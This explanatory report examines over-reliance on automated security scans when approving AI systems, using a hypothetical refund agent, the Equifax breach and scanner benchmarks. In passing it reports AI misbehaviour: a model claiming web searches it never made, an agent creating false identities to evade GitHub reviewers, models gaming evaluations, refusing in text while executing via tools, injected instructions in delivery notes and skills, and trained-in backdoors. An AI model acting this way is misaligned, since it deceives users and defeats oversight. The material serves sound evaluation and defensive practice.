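# Over-reliance on automated security scans when approving AI systems for deployment

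## What automated scans are and how they enter a release decision

An automated security scan is a check that one piece of software runs on another. When an organisation prepares to release an AI system, a scanning tool checks the system's code, files or model responses against a set of rules, known flaws or test prompts, and returns a report of possible problems. The report goes to the person or board that decides whether to release the system. Over-reliance occurs when they trust the result more than its accuracy warrants, or treat it as evidence about parts of the system that the scan never examined.

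Suppose an online shop is about to approve a customer-service agent, an AI system that can read customers' orders and issue refunds as well as answer questions. The agent runs on a language model that the company hosts itself. The reviewer who will sign the approval has reports from scans of the company's own code, the outside software libraries that code depends on, and the model file. A fourth report comes from a behavioural scan, which sends many test prompts to the model and scores the responses automatically. All four reports are clean, and the reviewer has to decide how far they support approving the agent.

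### What goes into a scan and what comes out

Much of the exact vocabulary for scans comes from a file format. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.0* (2019), a draft from an industry standards body, defines a common format for the output of tools that examine files without executing them. OASIS approved a later version, 2.1.0, as a standard in March 2020. The 2.0 draft defines a "run" as one use of a specified tool on a specified version of a specified set of targets, with specified settings. A run therefore doesn't cover later changes, such as a developer's edit to the refund code the next morning.

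In a run, the tool tests its targets against rules. Each rule is a single criterion, such as OASIS's example that variables must be initialised before use. Each result can include the rule's identifier, a location in a file, a severity level and a message. Scanners built for AI components return similar information. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a scanner for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The scanner reports the location of the evidence, the affected files, the reasoning, the risk category, the severity and a suggested fix.

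A behavioural scan requires a system that can respond to inputs. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* sends simulated attacks to a model or an application. An evaluator, which is a rule or model that classifies attacks as successful or unsuccessful, then scores each pair of attack and response. The attack success rate is the share of attacks classified as successful. The tool then produces a scorecard, which Microsoft says can help in deciding whether the system is ready for deployment.

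Each possible problem that a scan reports is called a finding. For example, a code scan might list the file and line where the refund agent's code appears to contain the password to the orders database. The finding is a false positive if the flaw is not real, say because the "password" is a dummy string in a test file. OASIS defines a false positive as a result that a user *decides* is not a problem, and users can decide wrongly. If a hurried developer dismisses a real password as a dummy, it disappears from the list of open problems just as a dummy would.

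A false negative is a real flaw that the scan does not report. For example, if the refund function never checks that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, and the code scanner has no rule for such a check, the flaw will not appear in the report. OASIS's list of definitions has an entry for false positives but none for false negatives, which makes sense for a file format because a list of results has no place for missing results.

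Counting a scan's false negatives requires knowing the right answers beforehand. *VibeGuard* (2026), which presents a security check for AI-generated code, tested it on eight small artificial projects. The researchers planted known flaws in seven, kept one clean as a control, and recorded whether the tool's pass-or-fail decision was correct for each. Knowing the answers makes it possible to measure both missed flaws and false alarms. *Securing the AI Agent* reports that its skill scanner, in its best-ranked configuration and under the looser of its scoring methods, caught 99.7% of the unsafe skills in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. The refund agent's reviewer has only the reports and so cannot count what the scans missed.

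A clean report is one with no findings, or none above the level that blocks release. If a company blocks only critical flaws, a dependency scan that lists two low-severity flaws in a date-formatting library produces a clean report. A scan mistakenly run on an empty folder also produces a clean report, because it has no findings.

### Four things that may need review

Scanning began with code and its dependencies, and the refund agent has both. Even there, a flaw may not be a coding mistake. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft secure software development framework from the US standards institute NIST, also counts poor configuration, incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities. The missing check on who owns an order is arguably an incorrect trust assumption, because the developer assumed that customers would ask only about their own purchases.

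The model file is a separate object that holds the numerical weights produced by training, and some file formats can also carry code that runs when the file is loaded. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes checks for this file, including checks for unsafe loading formats, lookalike models that pass for a trusted one, and silent edits to the weights. The framework explicitly excludes retrieval connectors, orchestration tools and deployment posture from its present scope. For the refund agent, this would leave out the link to the orders database, the software that turns the model's output into a refund, and the production settings. Limiting the scope this way is sensible, but a reader who sees only "model scan: passed" will not know that these parts were excluded.

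A model whose file contains no hidden code may still approve any refund if a user keeps pressing. Behaviour therefore has to be tested separately, and the methods for doing so are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a 2026 draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. Testing has become harder for the most capable models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

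The complete system includes the model, its tools, its permissions and the people who use it. A scan of one part may not show how the parts work together. For example, it may not show whether an agent can refund £20 or £20,000 without asking anyone, whether it can open every customer's orders or only those of the person in the conversation, or whether it reads delivery notes, which customers write themselves and could fill with instructions aimed at the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* illustrates the gap in its assessment of PyRIT, the open-source toolkit underneath Microsoft's red-teaming agent. The evaluation credits PyRIT with strengths in automated testing, multi-turn attacks, scoring and logging. It also finds limitations in tracking an agent's state, simulating attacks that exploit how an agent system coordinates its parts, and analysing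 behaviour over long stretches of activity.

### From scanner to signature

A scan result usually changes form several times before it reaches the person who decides, and each change can drop something.

The first handover is from scanner to report. Many tools write output in their own format, and a converter translates it into a shared one. If the shared format has no place for a piece of information, OASIS allows the converter to store it in a general-purpose field or leave it out. Losing the information about whether the scan finished is more serious. OASIS lists three signs that results are incomplete: a record that the tool's execution failed, an error-level notice from the tool, and a results list that is null (absent) rather than present but empty. An error-level notice means that the tool may not have applied every rule to every target.

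A change to GitLab's software shows how reviewers can miss a warning about incomplete results. GitLab, a platform for developing software, runs a code scanner called Semgrep and converts its output into a report. The conversion used to stop whenever it met an error-level notice. A customer complained that one file in a large project was causing the error and blocking the results for the rest. GitLab's *Do not fail upon SARIF 'toolExecutionNotifications' of level 'error'* describes a fix that writes the notice to a log and continues with the report. The developer who proposed the change was aware of the issue and quoted the OASIS passage on incomplete results. Partial results are surely more useful than none, but a reviewer who opens only the report may never see the warning.

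The second handover is from the report to a gate, a point in the release process that a system may pass only if it meets set conditions. *VibeGuard* proposes running its scan as an automatic step that blocks a merge or deployment, as a hook that stops the publishing command, or as a tool that an AI coding assistant runs before it suggests publishing. The security-scanning gate in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), for example, blocks any system that has an exposed secret, over-permissive infrastructure settings, a critical dependency risk or an unapproved network path.

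Whatever its conditions, a gate reduces detailed scan results to a yes or a no, which loses the most information when findings are ambiguous. The skill scanner in *Securing the AI Agent* classifies packages as "normal", "suspicious" or "malicious", because many contain dangerous patterns whose intent the scanner cannot establish. A pass-or-fail gate has to either pass or block the "suspicious" ones. A gate's decision can also depend on when the scan runs. In an example from OASIS, a developer introduces a problem and that night's scan, compared with the previous one, marks it as "new". The next night, the code is unchanged and the problem is still there, but the scan marks it as "existing". A gate that blocked only new findings would stop the release on the first night and allow it on the second.

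In the last handover, the gate's result goes to the person who signs off. Sign-off is the decision by a named person or body to approve a deployment and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, including risk that nobody tested for. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, the review board's gate for controlled production calls for pilot outcomes, cost and latency reports, a complete audit record, assigned responsibilities and an explicit acceptance of residual risk. Scan results are a small part of that packet. A busier or less formal organisation might give its reviewer four green ticks and a box to sign, and the ticks would not show the tool's version, the list of files, the rules somebody switched off or the findings somebody dismissed.

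In the refund-agent case, the code scanner could fail to read the one file that handles refunds and write an error to its log. The report would list no findings, because the scanner found none in the files it could read. The gate would check for critical findings, find none and pass. The reviewer would read "code scan: passed", and the company would be about to approve refund code that no tool has examined, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

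Record-keeping can preserve some of the information lost in the handovers. NIST's draft framework suggests that organisations record approvals, rejections and requests for exceptions as part of the workflow. It also allows them to automate decisions against set criteria if they review the process periodically. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) goes further, arguing for a gate that enforces verifiable claims about a model's training and release and keeps an auditable record of each decision to admit the model.

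### Why organisations scan

Scanning is still useful. A person who reads code carefully will tire long before the end of a large project, while a tool applies the same rule to every file. According to NIST, automating security practices reduces human effort, improves accuracy, reproducibility and comprehensiveness, and lets the organisation document and demonstrate what it did. An auditor can then find out a year later what the company checked before release and when.

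Staff time matters just as much. Red teaming, in which skilled people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, takes time that most organisations cannot spare. Microsoft points out that most companies lack the people to do it for every application, let alone to repeat it each time a model or prompt changes. The refund agent's prompt might change weekly, and a behavioural scan can run after each change. Without the scan, there would probably be no test at all. However, OASIS notes that some tools sample at random and give slightly different results from run to run unless the user fixes the starting value of the random number generator.

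In its security guidance, Microsoft tells organisations to require red-team evidence before approving an agent for production, rather than relying on design documents or developers' assurances alone. An automated scan is a real improvement when it replaces a developer's assurance.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Researchers studied over-reliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms long before automated scans of language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called this over-reliance "misuse", which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. A related term, automation bias, is the tendency to rely on an automated result more than its accuracy warrants. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

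An error of omission happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The refund agent's reviewer would make one by seeing that the code scan listed nothing, looking no further, and approving the system with the order-ownership flaw still in it. An error of commission happens when people follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. A team might act on a mistaken finding and replace a sound library with a worse one. A reviewer could also make this error by acting on a "ready for deployment" verdict after a colleague had watched the agent refund the wrong customer in a trial. The main risk with a clean report is an error of omission, because the report gives the reader nothing to act on and no particular place to look.

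Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people ignore a tool that would have helped them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, notes that research has found that people often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too heavily. A development team that has investigated forty false positives in a row may stop opening the scanner's reports, and may then miss a real exposed password.

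The outcome alone doesn't show whether either failure occurred. A reviewer who knew exactly what a good scan covered, and had other people test the rest, may still be unlucky and approve a system with a hidden flaw. Another may approve systems for years just because four scans passed, without any visible harm. In Skitka's simulated flight task, participants with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than those without one, but they performed better overall. Removing the scans from the refund agent's review would probably make the decision worse.

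## Setting out what is being approved and which scans cover it

The refund agent's reviewer should write down what the company is about to release before opening any of the four reports. The code scan lists code files and the model scan lists one model file, so a reviewer who starts with the reports may think the system consists only of those files.

### Describing the release

The refund agent changes most weeks, so its name doesn't identify what the company is approving. The description should include a cryptographic hash of the model, a short string computed from a file's contents. Two files can share a name and a version number, but if a single byte differs, in practice the hash will too. The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, also needs a version number, because adding "be generous with unhappy customers" could change who gets money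 back without any change to the code.

The description also needs to list the agent's tools and what each one permits. Suppose one tool looks up an order and another pays a refund of up to £100 without asking a member of staff. The £100 limit holds whatever the model writes if the payment code enforces it correctly, but a persistent customer might persuade the model to ignore a limit that is set only in the system prompt. The lookup tool has a similar problem if its database account can read every order, because then only the surrounding code stops one customer from seeing another's purchases.

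The data sources include everything the model reads, such as orders, the returns policy and the delivery notes that customers write. The users are anyone with a shop account, and some of them presumably want money they aren't owed. Hosting covers the production servers, their settings and their network connections.

The description ends with a list of the harms that matter to this company. For the shop, these might be paying the wrong customer, paying too much or twice, showing one person's address to another, and following an instruction hidden in a delivery note. A scanner's built-in categories can't replace this list, because a general-purpose tool has no information about which customer owns which order.

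Any such list of harms will be incomplete. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI researchers took real, anonymised conversations and had newer models write the next reply. They found that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser tool as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web. Hardly anyone would have listed that harm in advance, which is a good reason to read some real or trial conversations before calling the list finished.

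### The coverage map

The reviewer can then use the description and the reports to build a coverage map, a table that lists each part and risk of the system alongside the test, if any, that covered it. Suppose the map looks like this.

| Part or risk | What a scan examined | What the company will release | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own code | Monday's version (code scan) | Wednesday's version, with an edit to the refund function | Different configuration |
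| Outside libraries listed in the project | The current list (dependency scan) | The same list | Examined |
| Other software on the server | Nothing | Whatever came with the server | Not examined |
| Model file | The file as downloaded (model scan) | A compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware | Different configuration |
| Replies to hostile messages | The model with prompt version 12 and no tools (behavioural scan) | The model with prompt version 14 and two tools | Different configuration |
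| Refunds to the wrong customer | Nothing | The lookup and refund tools working together | Not examined |
| Refunds above £100, or paid twice | Nothing | The refund tool and its limit | Not examined |
| One customer seeing another's order | Nothing | A database account that can read every order | Not examined |
| Instructions hidden in delivery notes | Nothing | A model that reads the notes | Not examined |
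| Hosting and network settings | Nothing | The production servers | Not examined |

The four clean reports produced only one row marked "examined". That mark means only that the tool scanned what the company will release. It doesn't measure how many real flaws the tool would have caught there, which depends on the tool's detection rate.

The row on refunds to the wrong customer is fair even though the code scanner read Monday's lookup function, because the scanner has no rule for checking who owns an order. The behavioural scan doesn't cover this risk either, because it tested the model without tools, and the model can't issue refunds without them. Refunding the wrong customer is the most expensive mistake the agent could make, and a map that listed only parts, with no rows for risks, would have hidden that neither scan tested for it.

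Rows marked "different configuration" need some judgement. If Wednesday's change only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, Monday's scan is nearly as good as a new one. After an edit to the refund function, running the scan again probably takes less time than debating whether it's needed. The difference in the model file also matters, because a conversion tool wrote the compressed copy, and a check for hidden code in the original can't rule out hidden code in the copy.

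A coverage map can have gaps too, because the team that built the agent will tend to leave out whatever it forgot to build safeguards for. Somebody from outside the team should therefore add rows. The map can also grow until nobody reads it, and a table full of "examined" entries can be as falsely reassuring as four green ticks. The case for using a map rests on reasoning about where omissions come from, and it seems nobody has measured whether reviewers who draw one approve fewer flawed systems. Still, one person made the refund agent's map in a few hours at most, and it showed six untested rows.

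### How scope errors show in a report

A scan of the wrong version is the easiest error to catch if the report identifies what the tool scanned. The reviewer compares the code version, file hash and prompt number with those in the description, and can also check the scan's date. The target's address may reveal a scan of the wrong environment. For example, it might contain "staging", a common name for a rehearsal copy of a production system. Such a copy may have invented customers and looser settings. If the report gives neither a version nor an address, the reviewer can't tell what the tool examined and shouldn't mark the row as if the scan covered the release.

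Even when a scan matches the deployed system in every version and setting, the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A behavioural scan can therefore understate a model's safety in use as well as overstate it, and the wording of the test scenario may matter as much as the software versions.

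Testing a model without its tools is a more serious mistake when the system being approved is an agent. Signs of this mistake in the scan report are a target that is a bare model rather than an application, and transcripts that contain only text. A headline "refusal rate" is another sign, because it is usually based on the model's written replies.

A model's written refusal is poor evidence that it didn't take the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the text refused a harmful request while the model's tool calls carried it out. With system prompts that reinforced safety, 219 such cases remained. This is a count, not a rate, but it shows that such prompts don't eliminate the problem. They also tested runtime governance contracts, which reduced information leaks in every model but didn't detectably deter models from attempting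 forbidden tool calls. The refund agent could similarly tell a customer that it won't issue a refund and then issue it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found, using 2,304 prompts, that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal eliminated only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, and mostly the model then made no call at all rather than a safe one. A reviewer therefore can't just slightly discount a text-only result to account for the missing tools. The agent needs to be tested with its tools connected (to a dummy payment system, for example).

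Single-message tests also leave out what customers do after a refusal. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic, another developer of frontier models, argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A customer whom the agent turns down can rephrase the request ten times, and the scan didn't cover this if every transcript in the report is one message long.

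A vendor's scan can be accurate, recent and well made but cover a different use. For example, the developer of the shop's model might publish a clean behavioural scan of the same model working as a general chat assistant. The report would list the developer's own product as the target, with default settings, and the test prompts might cover weapons or malware but not orders. The shop can reasonably count the scan towards the row on replies to hostile messages, with a note that the prompt was different. The scan provides no evidence about refunds, because the worst outcome the vendor tested for was a bad answer and the shop's agent moves money. Some vendors may send only a certificate or a summary page, which doesn't contain enough detail to support any row.

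Assets missing from the inventory are the hardest to spot, because a tool scans only the targets someone gives it, so a forgotten server doesn't appear in the results. Occasionally the reviewer can spot a gap from a total, as when a dependency report covers 11 libraries but the running agent loads 40. Otherwise the reviewer needs a list from another source, such as the hosting bill, the programs running on the production server, or the accounts that can open the orders database.

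### The Equifax scan of 2017

The credit reporting company Equifax scanned for a flaw it knew about, didn't find it, and lost the personal data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States. This account comes from *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO relied largely on Equifax's own documents and officials and did not independently assess the company's security controls.

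On 8 March 2017, a US government cybersecurity team published a notice about a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used open-source framework for building web applications. The flaw let attackers run commands on affected systems. Equifax circulated the notice among its system administrators, but the recipient list was out of date, and the notice never reached the people responsible for installing the fix.

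The company also scanned its open-source components for the flaw on 9 March and found none using an affected version of Struts, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, a trade-press account of the House Oversight Committee's investigation. The committee heard that the scan missed the flaw because it ran on the root directory, the top-level folder of a file system. The vulnerable copy was evidently in a folder that the scan didn't reach. GAO describes a scan a week after the flaw became public, which also failed to detect it on the company's online dispute portal, a website where people contest errors in their credit reports. The different dates suggest two scans, and the explanation about the root directory applies to the earlier one.

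On 10 March, unidentified outsiders scanned Equifax's systems for the same flaw and found it on the portal. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took no data. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials called a separate incident, and lasted about 76 days. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the portal's three databases into 48 unrelated ones.

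A second tool, meant to inspect Equifax's network traffic for malicious activity, was failing unnoticed. A digital certificate it needed had expired, so encrypted traffic went through without inspection. According to GAO, this began about ten months before the breach. On 29 July, an administrator renewed the certificate and soon noticed signs of an intrusion. The next day, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), the company identified several vulnerabilities in the portal's code and shut the portal down.

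The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) records that the committee's Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former Equifax employees. Their first key finding was that the breach was "entirely preventable". The scan was only one of the causes; GAO also lists the expired certificate, the lack of separation between databases and the poor control of passwords. Equifax was looking for a known flaw across old systems, not approving a new one.

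The scope error still carries over. "No affected components found" would have been true both of a company with no vulnerable copy of Struts and of one whose scan looked in the wrong folder. If a coverage map had included a row for the dispute portal, somebody would have had to ask which scan had reached it. But that would have worked only if the portal was already on the list and the question went to someone who knew where its software was.

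### Tested and released configurations of AI systems

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an organisation approved an AI system based on a security scan and then released a different configuration. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because a company may fix the mistake without disclosing it or never notice it at all.

In the nearest cases, the testers chose to test a system that differed from the public one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that an Anthropic agent had studied real people's profiles and created false online identities to get past human reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports Anthropic's reply that the test settings did not reflect its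 standard production models and that the normal layers of protection were off. AISI answered that testing models with safeguards off and open internet access is routine. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that evaluations inside the laboratories also often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions.

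Both sides can be right, because switching the safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what a model might do if they fail, but it can't show how well they work. The shop has the reverse problem. If its behavioural scan ran with a message filter switched on, the clean result might be due to the filter rather than the model, and it would give little assurance about how the model would respond to a customer whose wording got past the filter.

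## Reading scans of code, dependencies and model files

Suppose the shop reruns its scans on Wednesday's code and the compressed model file, and marks both "examined" on the coverage map. How much assurance that mark gives depends on how each kind of scanner works and how many known flaws it catches in tests.

### Static analysis of the company's own code

A static analysis tool examines code without running it. Rule-based tools break the code into functions, variables and calls, and look for patterns that match their rules. Some also trace data through the program. If the refund agent's code pasted a customer's message straight into a database query, such a tool could trace the message to the query and report a possible SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a database command.

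A clean report means that none of the tool's active rules matched the code it managed to read. The missing check on who owns an order is hard to find this way because the flaw is an absence of code. The lookup function takes an order number, fetches the order and returns it, which are all ordinary steps. Whether it needs an ownership check depends on who will use it, since a tool for the shop's own staff could rightly open any order. The refund agent could correctly establish who someone is (authentication) but fail to check what that person may do (authorisation).

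Scanners are even less able to detect design errors. Suppose the shop decided that the agent should pay as soon as a customer reports a broken parcel, without requiring a photograph or a return. The code would implement that bad decision correctly, so a scanner that checks code against coding rules would report nothing.

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) measured how many of the flaws that code scanners can find in principle are found in practice. Pellew and Raza used 26 small Python web applications, about 20,000 lines in all, that had been given flaws on purpose for teaching or hacking contests. They labelled 676 real flaws by hand, plus 120 traps, passages that look dangerous but are safe. A scanner got credit for a flaw if it named the right file, an acceptable category and a line within ten lines of the labelled ones. If it failed to finish a project, the main scoring counted every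 flaw in that project as missed.

The 15 scanners tested fall into three groups. Three were established rule-based tools. Ten were general-purpose language models that could open and search the files, all given the same instructions. Two were specialised systems that combine a language model with a process designed for security work. The table shows all the rule-based and specialised tools and some of the general-purpose models.

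| Scanner | Group | Labelled flaws found | Findings that matched a flaw | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 17.5% | 20.5% | 25 of 26 |
| Snyk Code | Rule-based | 16.7% | 28.2% | 25 of 26 |
| SonarQube | Rule-based | 6.5% | 61.1% | 26 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 49.8% | 78.5% | 23 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 45.6% | 79.0% | 19 of 26 |
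| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General-purpose | 26.3% | 92.7% | 24 of 26 |
| Grok 3 | General-purpose | 19.7% | 83.7% | 21 of 26 |
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised | 80.9% | 38.8% | 26 of 26 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialised | 7.7% | 60.5% | 26 of 26 |

The rule-based tools missed more than 80% of the flaws. They came closest to the language models on flaws with a recognisable form, such as passwords left in the code, though they still missed many. The gap was widest on flaws that require working out what the code does. General-purpose models found 95% of the SQL injection flaws, compared with 32% for the rule-based tools.

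A careful scan can still miss a great deal. The SecLab agent, an open-source tool from GitHub's security team, picks three to five kinds of threat for each project, investigates those in depth, and doesn't look for others. A reviewer who received a clean report from it would need to know which threats it had covered.

Kolega.Dev found by far the most flaws, with about three false positives for every two correct findings. Pellew and Raza disclose that they developed it, and they published the labels, raw outputs and scoring code so others can check the result. Their main score gives detection nine times the weight of precision, which favours a tool that flags a lot. With equal weights, five general-purpose models score higher than Kolega.Dev, and the SecLab agent scores lower than two of the three rule-based tools. These figures contradict their claim that specialised tools beat general-purpose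 models, and general-purpose models beat rule-based tools, whatever weights are used.

None of these percentages gives the miss rate for the refund agent's code. The benchmark covers only Python, and its applications average about 26 flaws each, far more than most production code of that size would have. All the tools ran with default settings, so a team that tuned its rules might do better. The applications are public, so the language models may have been trained on them, flaws included. The scoring counts any unmatched finding as a false positive, even if it's a real flaw that the labellers overlooked. The headline rates also pool 18 families of flaw, so they can't show how often a tool would detect a missing ownership check.

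Still, the low rates for older tools don't seem specific to this benchmark. Pellew and Raza cite a test in which the security company Fluid Attacks ran 36 scanners on one large JavaScript and TypeScript application. The best fully automated tool found 22.7% of the known flaws. A clean rule-based scan is therefore weak evidence that the refund code has no flaws.

### Dependency scans

A dependency scanner checks the version of each outside library a project lists against a database of published flaws. A clean report means that on the day of the scan, no listed version matched an entry serious enough to block the release. The result can change overnight, even if the refund agent hasn't changed, when someone publishes a flaw in a library it already uses.

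The database can't contain unpublished flaws, and there may be many. Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, reported on 2 November that it had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629. The company reports a flaw to the maintainers first and publishes the details later. Until a flaw is public, a dependency scan of an affected library will probably come back clean, even though the finder and the maintainers know about the flaw and attackers with similar tools might too.

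A lookup also doesn't show how the shop uses a library. The refund agent could call a sound payment library with the wrong customer's order, and the scan would correctly report no flaw in the library. Conversely, the scan can report a serious flaw in a function that the agent never calls. RealVuln's detection rates don't apply here, because the benchmark leaves out flaws in outside components.

### Testing the running application

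Dynamic testing sends crafted inputs to a running application and checks the responses for signs of a flaw. The shop has no such scan of the refund agent. If it ordered one, a clean report would mean that the tool detected no signs of a flaw in the responses to the inputs it tried on the pages it reached.

In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Burp Suite Professional, a widely used commercial scanner, on 200 prepared cases in two web applications built for teaching. It caught 70 of the 87 vulnerable cases (80.5%) and wrongly flagged 21 of the 113 safe ones (18.6%).

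That figure is not directly comparable with Semgrep's much lower 17.5%, because the two come from different flaws in different applications. Sun and colleagues used four types of flaw, all of which can leave visible traces in a response, and ran one of the applications at its lowest security setting so that the attacks would work. They included no authorisation or design flaws. They also gave the same 200 cases to six language models, which caught between 95.4% and 100% of the vulnerable cases but flagged between 49.6% and 85% of the safe ones. A high detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a tool that flagged everything would detect every vulnerable case.

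Missing ownership checks are also hard to find with dynamic testing. If one customer requests another's order and gets it, the server returns a normal page with no error. A scanner logged in as one customer cannot detect that the order belongs to somebody else. A tester could give the scanner two accounts and a list of which orders belong to each, but then a person has supplied the rule that the scanner lacked.

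Automated tests can run a line of code millions of times without exposing a flaw in it. Developers heavily test FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

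*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability in FFmpeg, which divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 also means "no slice here". This causes no trouble in ordinary video, which has only a few slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 slices, however, a real slice is numbered 65,535, and the program writes data outside the memory it should use. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

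Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The maintainers have since fixed it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing what its model can do, and the announcement doesn't explain how anyone arrived at five million. The mechanism doesn't depend on that number, though, because the line works correctly on ordinary video however many times it runs.

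Developers often measure their tests by coverage, the share of lines of code that run at least once during testing. Suppose the shop's team writes a test in which a customer asks for a refund on her own order. The test could pass and run every line of the refund function, giving 100% coverage, without checking what happens when a customer enters a stranger's order number. A reviewer who sees a coverage figure should ask which inputs the tests used, and whether any of them were requests the system should refuse.

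### Model files

Some model-file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry code. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. A model-file scanner reads those instructions without running them and looks for any that don't belong in a model, such as a command to contact an outside server. Other formats, such as safetensors, hold only the weights and their labels.

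A clean report means the scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the copy of the file it read. The scanner can miss instructions that its rules don't cover. If the shop can get the model in a weights-only format, it avoids most of this problem and no longer has to rely on the scanner to catch hidden code.

Scanning a model file for hidden code can't find a behavior that somebody trained into the model, such as approving any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. That behavior would be spread across millions of ordinary-looking numbers, with no suspicious instruction to find. Comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published would show whether anyone had altered the file since publication, but not whether the developer's own training had gone wrong. The model scan also can't detect the missing ownership check, because that flaw is outside the model file.

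Neither RealVuln nor the Burp Suite test included model files, so the reviewer can't use a detection rate from either for this row of the map.

### Add-on skills for agents

The shop might install a skill, a package of instructions and scripts, that lets the refund agent look up parcels on a courier's website. A harmful version could contain no faulty code but instruct the agent to send customers' addresses somewhere else. A scanner that checks only the scripts would miss that instruction.

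In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) compared scanners on 345 skills that each contained a known harmful change. They took 165 of the skills from Skill-Inject, a benchmark by other researchers, and made the other 180 by altering 20 apparently clean skills in nine ways each. They ran two of the scanners both on rules alone and with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a detection only when a scanner's finding concerned the planted change.

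| Scanner | Language model | Found in the 180 generated skills | Found in the 165 Skill-Inject skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 25.0–26.1% | 29.7–31.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.9% | 78.8–79.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.9–93.9% | 47.3–85.5% |
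| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

On the Skill-Inject skills, Cisco's scanner found about four in five planted changes with the language model switched on, but only one in 165 with it off. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, SkillSecurer's rates fell to 91.7% and 97.0%, and the competing scanners' rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on the generated skills. A "Skill scan: passed" result is therefore close to meaningless unless the report gives the scanner's settings and the model it used.

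A scanner can also flag a harmful skill without finding the harmful part. When run without a language model, SkillSpector reported at least one problem in 80% of the Skill-Inject skills but identified the planted change in only about 30%. A team whose report missed the planted change could fix the problem it did describe, see a clean rescan and install the skill with the harmful instruction still inside.

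SkillSecurer is the researchers' own tool, and some of their choices may have helped it. They built the 180 generated skills from ones in which SkillSecurer had found nothing, so it had no unrelated findings at the start, while the other scanners may have had some. A second language model judged whether the competitors' findings concerned the planted change, which is why some results are ranges. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments in 52 of the 64 cases they checked. Even so, SkillSpector's near-perfect results suggest that adding a capable model does help.

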